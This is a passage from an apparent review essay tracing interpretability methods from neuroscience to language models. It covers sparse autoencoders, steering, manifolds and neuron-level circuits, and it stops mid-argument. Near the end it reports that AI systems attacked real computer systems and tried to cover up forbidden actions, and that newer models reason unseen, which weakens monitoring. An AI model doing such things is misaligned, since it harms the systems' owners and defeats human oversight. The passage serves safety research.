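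Researchers can also reason directly from the wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted that six cell types in the fly's visual system help detect the orientation of shapes, and left physiologists to test this. Such reasoning benefits from decades of work on orientation-tuned cells, and Jonas and Kording's algorithms had no equivalent body of work to draw on. But the wiring alone doesn't show which state the brain is in. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, points out that a simulation based on wiring represents a single state with assumed dynamics, whereas chemical signals and learning keep changing a living brain.

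### A defence of single-cell tuning

Low-rank wiring explains how a population can follow a simple rule, but the rule does not determine each cell's tuning. Rotating a cloud of points in state space preserves the distances between them, and later cells can read out the same information by adjusting their weights. Because each axis represents one neuron, the rotation changes every neuron's tuning curve. This freedom to change tuning while preserving the information is called rotational symmetry.

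In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that real neurons lack this freedom because they cannot fire at negative rates and spiking uses energy. Suppose two neurons represent two independent variables, *a* and *b*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could represent one variable, or, after a 45-degree rotation, both neurons could represent mixtures of the two.

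| Arrangement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Average total firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable each | *a* + 1 | *b* + 1 | 2 |
| Mixed | (*a* + *b*)/√2 + √2 | (*a* − *b*)/√2 + √2 | 2.83 |

The added constants are the smallest that keep the firing rates from falling below zero. Mixed neurons need a larger constant because both variables can lower a neuron's rate at once. Mixed neurons carry the same information but fire 41 percent more, so an efficient brain should have each neuron encode only one variable.

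The result depends on which combinations of *a* and *b* occur. If the two were never large together, so that their sizes always added up to 1 or less, the mixed neurons would need a constant of only 0.71 each and would use less energy. Whittington and Dorrell accept this dependence on the task. This dependence may help explain why the mixed cells that Rigotti and colleagues found in the prefrontal cortex exist alongside cells with simple tuning, though some mixed cells, like the one that solved exclusive-or, are also useful in their own right.

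If efficiency shapes tuning in this way, a cell's tuning can help reveal the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell use a version of exclusive-or with a third input that gives the correct answer directly. When this input is strong, an artificial network uses it and represents the four stimuli with two neurons. When it is weak, the network gives each stimulus its own neuron. The difference is visible in single neurons, but it would also be visible in the population, because the first solution groups the stimuli by answer and the second keeps all four apart. The example therefore shows that tuning is informative, but not that it is indispensable.

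Their biological example compares grid cells with place cells, which typically fire in one part of an environment. When a rat explores an arena, PCA plots of the two populations look very similar, but the individual cells are clearly tuned differently. That difference led researchers to propose that place cells support memory while grid cells represent features of space that apply in many environments. A researcher with only the plots might have missed this. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the comparison is "slightly a straw man", because other analyses would separate the two populations. For instance, place cells can change where they fire when the animal enters a new environment, and such changes would show up in the plots.

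They think most other biological details, including ion channels, usually have little influence on which algorithm a brain uses. The crab's stomach circuit is consistent with this, since very different conductances can produce the same rhythm. But they call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing what a brain area computes and how, and researchers don't yet know either for much of vision.

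## Artificial networks from neurons to features and directions, 2018 to 2025

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, read all its weights and remove any part of it. They still began as physiologists had, by asking what single units respond to. Much of the early work used image networks, in which a unit responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in a picture. *Network Dissection* (2017) recounts that people who inspected a network trained only to classify scenes judged that some of its units detected objects.

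### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more to a network than other units do. They adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ)

Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is a unit's average activity for the class of image that activates it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that averages 6 for cats and 4 for everything else scores 0.2. The researchers then ablated units by holding their activity at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

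In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Selective units did not appear to matter more in a 50-layer network either. Morcos and colleagues compared these results with the mixed cells that Rigotti and colleagues had found in the prefrontal cortex, and warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

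The index that Morcos and colleagues used covers only selectivity for a class. A unit that detects wheels responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it would score low even though its role is easy to state. They acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features of this kind. Removing one unit at a time can also miss functions that several units share, as with the microprocessor. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a replication that confirmed the result for single units, but in which removing many units cumulatively gave signs that selectivity helps.

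Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problems of ablation by penalising class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, reported interpretable units that clearly affected the network's behaviour. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of the 512 units in one late layer, they marked the parts of each image where the unit was most active, then measured how well these overlapped with the parts that another program had labelled with concepts such as snow, trees and heads. One unit matched aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not among the training labels.

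The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing larger sets had very different effects on ski resorts and on scenes in general:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy across all 365 scenes |
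|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

This result is compatible with the 2018 one. Morcos and colleagues measured performance over all classes, which barely changes when a network can no longer recognise one of 365 scene types. Bau and colleagues also found that the most interpretable units were those important to many scene types, and a class-selectivity index gives such units low scores.

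The ski-resort lesions resemble the ones that seemed to reveal Donkey Kong transistors, but here the researchers also knew what each unit responded to, and this agreed with the effects of the lesions. They found similar agreement in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units took away more than half the area covered by trees, and the network filled in the buildings behind them. Switching on 20 door units could add a door to a building but not to the sky, so the units' effect depended on the rest of the picture.

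### More features than neurons

Many units have no simple description. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. A researcher who knows only that it is active can't tell which of them is present.

One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, the state space of an artificial network. Suppose two neurons, whose activity can be negative, represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit takes the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero.

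| Features present | Activity of the two neurons | Reading for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when only one feature is present and fails completely when all three are, so it suits sparse features, which are usually absent. The first neuron responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic.

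Polysemanticity can also have causes other than superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If it fires for one word, the average prediction error (cross-entropy, in nats) is 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is only 0.69, so training favours a neuron with two meanings.

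### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the neurons' activity. It is a second network, trained on recordings from the first, and works in four steps:

1. It takes the activity of all the neurons in a layer at one moment, ***x***.
2. It multiplies ***x*** by a set of weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. This gives an activation *f*ᵢ for each feature, and most of these should be zero.
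3. It rebuilds the neurons' activity as ***x̂*** = ***b*** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ***d***ᵢ, where ***d***ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and ***b*** is a constant.
4. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss, |***x*** − ***x̂***|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. *λ* sets the balance between them. In the example above, if the autoencoder has learned feature 2, the second part is *λ* × 1 for the activity (−0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder instead describes the same activity along the two neurons' own axes, it needs amounts of 0.5 and 0.87, and the second part is *λ* × 1.37. Training therefore favours learning the feature, because that makes the penalty smaller.

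The idea came partly from neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to proposals by Barlow and others that the brain represents information with sparse signals. In the 1990s, researchers broke each natural image into a few active components and found that the components resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex.

### What the 2023 study found

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a very small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion samples of the layer's activity and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) were Arabic, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly.

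No single neuron was equivalent to the feature. Its direction had weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity most closely matched the feature's responded to a mixture of languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

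The Arabic feature was a hand-picked easy case, so the researchers also compared features and neurons more generally. One researcher scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples of both strong and weak activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher couldn't even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. In another test, a language model used written descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers argued for neurons again in 2026.

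The features also described the layer incompletely. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5 percent, but it had 256 features for every neuron.

For many purposes a feature is a better unit than a neuron, but researchers can still study it in the same way, by plotting its tuning curve and ablating it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts neurons, directions and autoencoder features all as units, because each reduces to one number that depends on the input. The autoencoder describes each moment's activity separately and contains no rule for what the features will do next, so it is closer to Barlow's sparse code than to the latent dynamics that physiologists looked for in the motor cortex.

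### Directions and the Hopfieldian view

In the same month, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, identified mechanistic interpretability with the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience and proposed a Hopfieldian alternative. They studied representations across many units instead of neurons and circuits.

Zou and colleagues' method imitates brain imaging. To study honesty, for example, they give a language model matched prompts that call for honest or dishonest answers, record its activity and fit a linear model to find the direction that separates the two. They can then monitor honesty by measuring the activity along that direction, or try to change the model's behaviour by shifting the activity along it, which is called steering. These techniques raised a model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

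They also argued that circuits probably can't explain neural networks fully, even in principle, because some networks keep working after losing entire layers. This argument is weak because a circuit with redundant parts would survive the same damage. The crab's stomach rhythm, for example, tolerates large changes in its synapses, even though neurons and their connections explain it well.

Their approach was Hopfieldian in what it studied, but it made little use of the dynamics. A direction for honesty is a weighted sum over many units, much like the population vector for reaching, and it doesn't predict how the activity will change. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) went further by describing a language model's reasoning as movement between representation spaces, although it kept only one principal component per layer.

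Steering has since produced uneven results. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a direction can capture an accidental property of the examples instead of the intended concept. *RepBench* (2026) cites evidence that success varies sharply with the concept and the layer. More examples may not help, because a stable direction can still be the wrong one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), about 150 pairs of examples were enough to stabilize the direction for most of 36 datasets.

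### How a language model tracks line length

Another possible problem is that some quantities don't lie along a straight direction. Anthropic published a detailed example in October 2025, which is now also available as an archival paper. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. In one prompt, each line could hold 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model had to start a new line. The model receives only tokens, which aren't marked with their lengths, so it has to work out the character count.

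A linear regression predicted the count from the model's activity with an *R*² of 0.985. This showed that the activity contained information about the count, but not whether the counts lay along a straight line. To see how they were arranged, the researchers averaged the activity in an early layer for every count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, and the 150 points formed a twisted curve within those six dimensions.

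Ten features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder covered the same curve. Each was active over a range of character counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues compared these features to place cells. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strength indicated a position between them on the curve.

The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the line. The comparison takes place in attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose both quantities lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. If a head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, a count lines up with a width five characters greater. The dot product of the two is then

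cos(2° × (characters remaining − 5))

The product of the count and width representations peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line of text. If the representations lay on a straight line instead of a circle, their product would keep growing as the text filled the available width. The peak on a circle is shallow, and the product is still 0.87 with 20 characters remaining. The model's actual curve bends through more dimensions, which separates nearby counts better. The model also combines several attention heads that rotate the curve by different amounts, because one head alone produces much the same output for five characters remaining as for 17.

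Interventions supported this account. Removing activity in the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing that activity with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found that a pair of at signs, which marks positions in some files of code changes, could interfere with the heads that count characters. Inserting it into the prompt disrupted the line break, whereas most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects.

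This is the closest of these studies to the population view in neuroscience, because it links a manifold to the weights that transform it. But it doesn't describe latent dynamics like those proposed for the motor cortex. At every position, heads in the first two layers attend to the last line break and estimate the count from the number and length of the tokens since then, instead of adding each token to a running total.

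The features were also essential to finding the manifold. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work without them and made little progress, partly because they hadn't separated the width of the line from the current count. The manifold then gave a simpler account than a long list of interactions between features, whose extra complexity they call a "complexity tax". They could draw the curve because they knew which quantity to vary. For the more semantic steps, such as choosing the next word, they still relied on features.

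Two 2026 papers applied the same idea to steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* found that pushing a model's activity in a straight line tended to move its predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the manifold kept them closer to it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Feucht and colleagues reported a similar result across several tasks and argued that steering depends on finding the right geometry, not just the right direction.

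### Are neurons a poor basis?

Describing a curve still requires axes, and two studies of image networks compared single neurons with combinations of neurons as axes. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. In one layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80 percent of the variance in activity, a share that took 2,782 neurons to match. For most layers, removing the largest components also reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of the most variable neurons.

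PCA guarantees part of this result, because it chooses the directions with the most variance. Removing a large component also removes more activity than removing one neuron, so the ablation did not compare equal disturbances. The user study is more informative about interpretability. Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two series of images for each neuron or component, one ordered by activation and one shuffled, and asked which series changed coherently. In every layer, people did better on average with components than with neurons.

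Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 481 participants, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, updated 2026). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. The units were either neurons or combinations of neurons found by non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that Jonas and Kording had applied to the microprocessor.

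| Network and test | Correct for neurons | Correct for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second test made it harder to succeed just by noticing that only one set showed, for example, monkeys. Combinations did better each time. People found them easier to interpret in deeper layers, while the interpretability of neurons did not change reliably with depth.

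Still, people were right about neurons more than three-quarters of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Neurons did much better here than in the 2023 language model, where their median score was 0, but the tests differed as well as the networks. Colin and colleagues used only images that strongly activated each unit, and Bricken and colleagues had warned that many polysemantic neurons look consistent until someone examines their weaker responses.

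## The return to single neurons in language models, 2026

In 2026 several research groups returned to single neurons in language models, arguing in part that earlier work had neglected a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. Looking only at the images or text that make a neuron fire does not reveal this effect.

Most of a language model's neurons are in its MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which alternate with layers of attention heads. For each token, the model keeps a running state of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this state and adds its output to it. In most recent models, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the state ***x*** and multiplies them, after passing one through a fixed function:

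*a* = SiLU(***g*** · ***x***) × (***u*** · ***x***)

SiLU(*z*) is *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum acts as a gate:

| Gate sum | Other sum | Activation *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

The neuron then adds *a**w*** to the running state. The vector ***w*** is the same for every input, so the neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of it. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

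The neuron's firing depends on ***g*** and ***u***, and its contribution depends on ***w***. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active for a prompt about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but both times it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

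### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for one narrow task (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with "like" rather than "likes". The researchers used 300 pairs of phrases to choose the neurons that mattered most and 40 others to test the choice. They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right verb form over the wrong one.

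A good circuit should be faithful and complete. It is faithful if the model still performs well when every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average activity, and complete if the model performs poorly when the neurons in the circuit are held at their averages. If the whole model scores 5, and scores 1 with all its neurons held at their averages, then a circuit that scores 4.6 alone has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model scores 1.2 with only the circuit held at its average, the completeness measure is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

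About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to this, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features largely because researchers had measured each MLP layer's output, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the activations *a* instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference.

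Arora and colleagues also traced how the model's chat version answers a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

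These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand, and changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. They acknowledged that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Rereading the evidence for superposition

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October, makes a claim about neurons in general, not just a few hundred useful ones that could be exceptions. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable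 by its most generous measure.

The essay also challenges the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network Inception v1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

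Many neurons in Inception v1's last layer had seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts, which Cammarata attributes to the model's architecture and weak tools. After standard architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than unrelated concepts. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most.

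This is good evidence against the usual reading of one famous network, but the language-model estimate is less secure because it depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the final neuron might count two. The estimate also depends on whether weaker activations are included, since they bring in more loosely related inputs. Cammarata discusses these choices and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

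Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Goodfire had been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

Superposition could also be absent from the neurons but present elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 MLP neurons all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be good units for describing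 the MLP layers, but the residual stream that connects those layers would still need a different description.

### Testing what the descriptions predict

Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token.

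The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, the average error of its predictions, rose by only 2.9 percent. This partly addresses Bricken and colleagues' warning about weak activations. A neuron may respond weakly to many kinds of text, but those responses seem to matter little to the model's predictions.

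Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each firing of a neuron, and how later parts of the model used the result, to find out how many functions the neuron had. They then grouped similar firings into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, mainly for Colorado, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

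AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

1. A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A language model predicted the neuron's activity token by token, for strong activations. Substituting these predictions for the real activity repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
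3. Agents used the description to write new text. It made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Using random text for comparison makes the 95 percent easier to reach. A description as broad as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost as well as the right description would. Accuracy in a balanced test can also hide many false alarms. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge wrongly expects it to fire in 5 percent of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for each real case. The second test is more demanding because the description has to stand in for the neuron inside the model.

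### What a small rise in loss can hide

A 2.9 percent rise in average loss can hide a large failure on a few tokens. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, the rise is 0.058 nats. Spread evenly, that rise would make the right token about 6 percent less probable than before. The same average could also come from 99 unaffected tokens and one on which the loss rose by 5.8 nats, which would make the right token about 330 times less probable. The model could therefore lose a skill that it uses once in 100 tokens.

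Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a similar objection to tests of sparse autoencoders, suggesting that an autoencoder might capture only 10 or 50 percent of a model's features and still raise the loss only slightly. Bushnaq expects this problem to get worse as models improve, because a small fraction of a very capable model's circuits might still predict most common tokens roughly right. Researchers could test this conjecture by measuring rare and difficult skills separately after removing the weak activations.

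The 92.2 percent figure also comes from one model and excludes the shared expert, a part of each MLP layer that is active for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that with the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share kept to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

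The main part of that study tested 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers measured how many neurons it had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which have no router or separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

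| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of that loss is a stricter standard, which may account for some of the rise. It is unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase in Gemma 3. The falling share supports the claim that large models are sparse, but explaining a single prediction requires examining more neurons in a larger model.

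### The router and the choice of text

Some of the clarity that Tigges and colleagues found may be due to the router. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are markedly less polysemantic than those in dense models. Because each expert receives only related tokens, the paper proposes treating whole experts as the units to interpret.

The 23-model study supports part of this. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is present. The router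 can't explain Cammarata's main estimate, because that estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

Any estimate of a neuron's selectivity also depends on the inputs researchers test. The patients' concept cells seemed more selective than they were because each patient saw only about 90 pictures. Ten billion tokens is a far larger sample, but it may still contain little of the text that matters most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), gibberish, or patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text but fails on a jailbreak would miss the behaviour investigators most want to predict.

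### One vector, several effects

To study what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap read the vector ***w*** with the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how small changes in the running state would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Shone and Dunlap can then list the words that the vector makes more likely.

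In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. This counts against the view that each layer uses its own code, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

Facts were less localised. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret them.

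The words "at once" limit what the 1 percent figure can show, because a neuron that adds ***w*** in one context and subtracts it in another may promote two unrelated sets of words without ever promoting both together. The J-lens also has errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute very noisy estimates, which corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards them.

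The same vector may not always have the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it was added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards its own task but together steered towards an unrelated one. The J-lens can't detect such effects because it multiplies every vector by the same matrix, so doubling the vector only doubles the reading. But Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and it isn't known whether neurons' output vectors do the same. One way to test this is to change a neuron's activity by several different amounts, as Arora and colleagues did with the "say a capital" neuron.

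### From readable neurons to behaviour

Even if most neurons have describable roles, researchers still have to explain how they produce a behaviour together. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for one token. Reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take about 800 hours and would not explain how the neurons interact. When Arora and colleagues looked for the connections that matter among their top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80 percent.

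The verb circuit is so much smaller partly because the score compares two forms of one verb, so anything that makes both forms more likely cancels out. Predicting the next token of ordinary text also depends on the topic, the style and the rest of the grammar. Researchers will probably find more small circuits by asking narrow questions, but those circuits may not together explain how a model handles a long argument or a plan.

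Every transistor in a microprocessor has a simple, known role as a switch, yet Jonas and Kording still could not find the adder. Neurons with meanings such as "Texas" are much more informative than transistors, and the Dallas circuit shows that researchers can sometimes assemble them into a sequence of steps, though in that case they already knew which steps to expect. The line-length example from the previous section is harder, because labeling all the neurons that respond to different character counts would not by itself reveal that the counts lie on a curve, or that attention heads rotate it.

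The 2026 results restore part of Barlow's neuron doctrine. In the models tested, many units have something like a trigger feature, and stronger firing is both easier to describe and more important to the model. Researchers can also reasonably start tracing a circuit from neurons, without first training a second network to find features. The results don't show that neurons and facts match one to one, or that single-neuron descriptions are enough to explain complex behaviour. Even the evidence for single neurons depends on more than tuning, because Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's modes by its connections, as Barlow's fuller description of a cell would require.

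### Safety uses and several levels of description

Neurons can be useful even when they are not completely explained. In Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them as ready-made tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. In tests of "unlearning" methods, they helped show that most of the methods seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

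Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same practical direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, and towards studying models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

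Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch fewer problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to such behaviour, and they may be able to find out without listing every neuron involved.

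The J-lens is an example of higher-level work. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used it to identify a small set of representations that a model can report and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. An investigator could monitor those representations for signs of an unstated plan, then trace the neurons behind any that looked suspicious.

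## How far the neuroscience precedent applies to artificial networks

The history of neuroscience suggests an argument against explaining language models by their parts:

1. Researchers who studied nervous systems and chips unit by unit missed functions that were there to find.
2. Interpretability researchers use similar methods on similar systems.
3. Interpretability researchers will therefore miss functions too.

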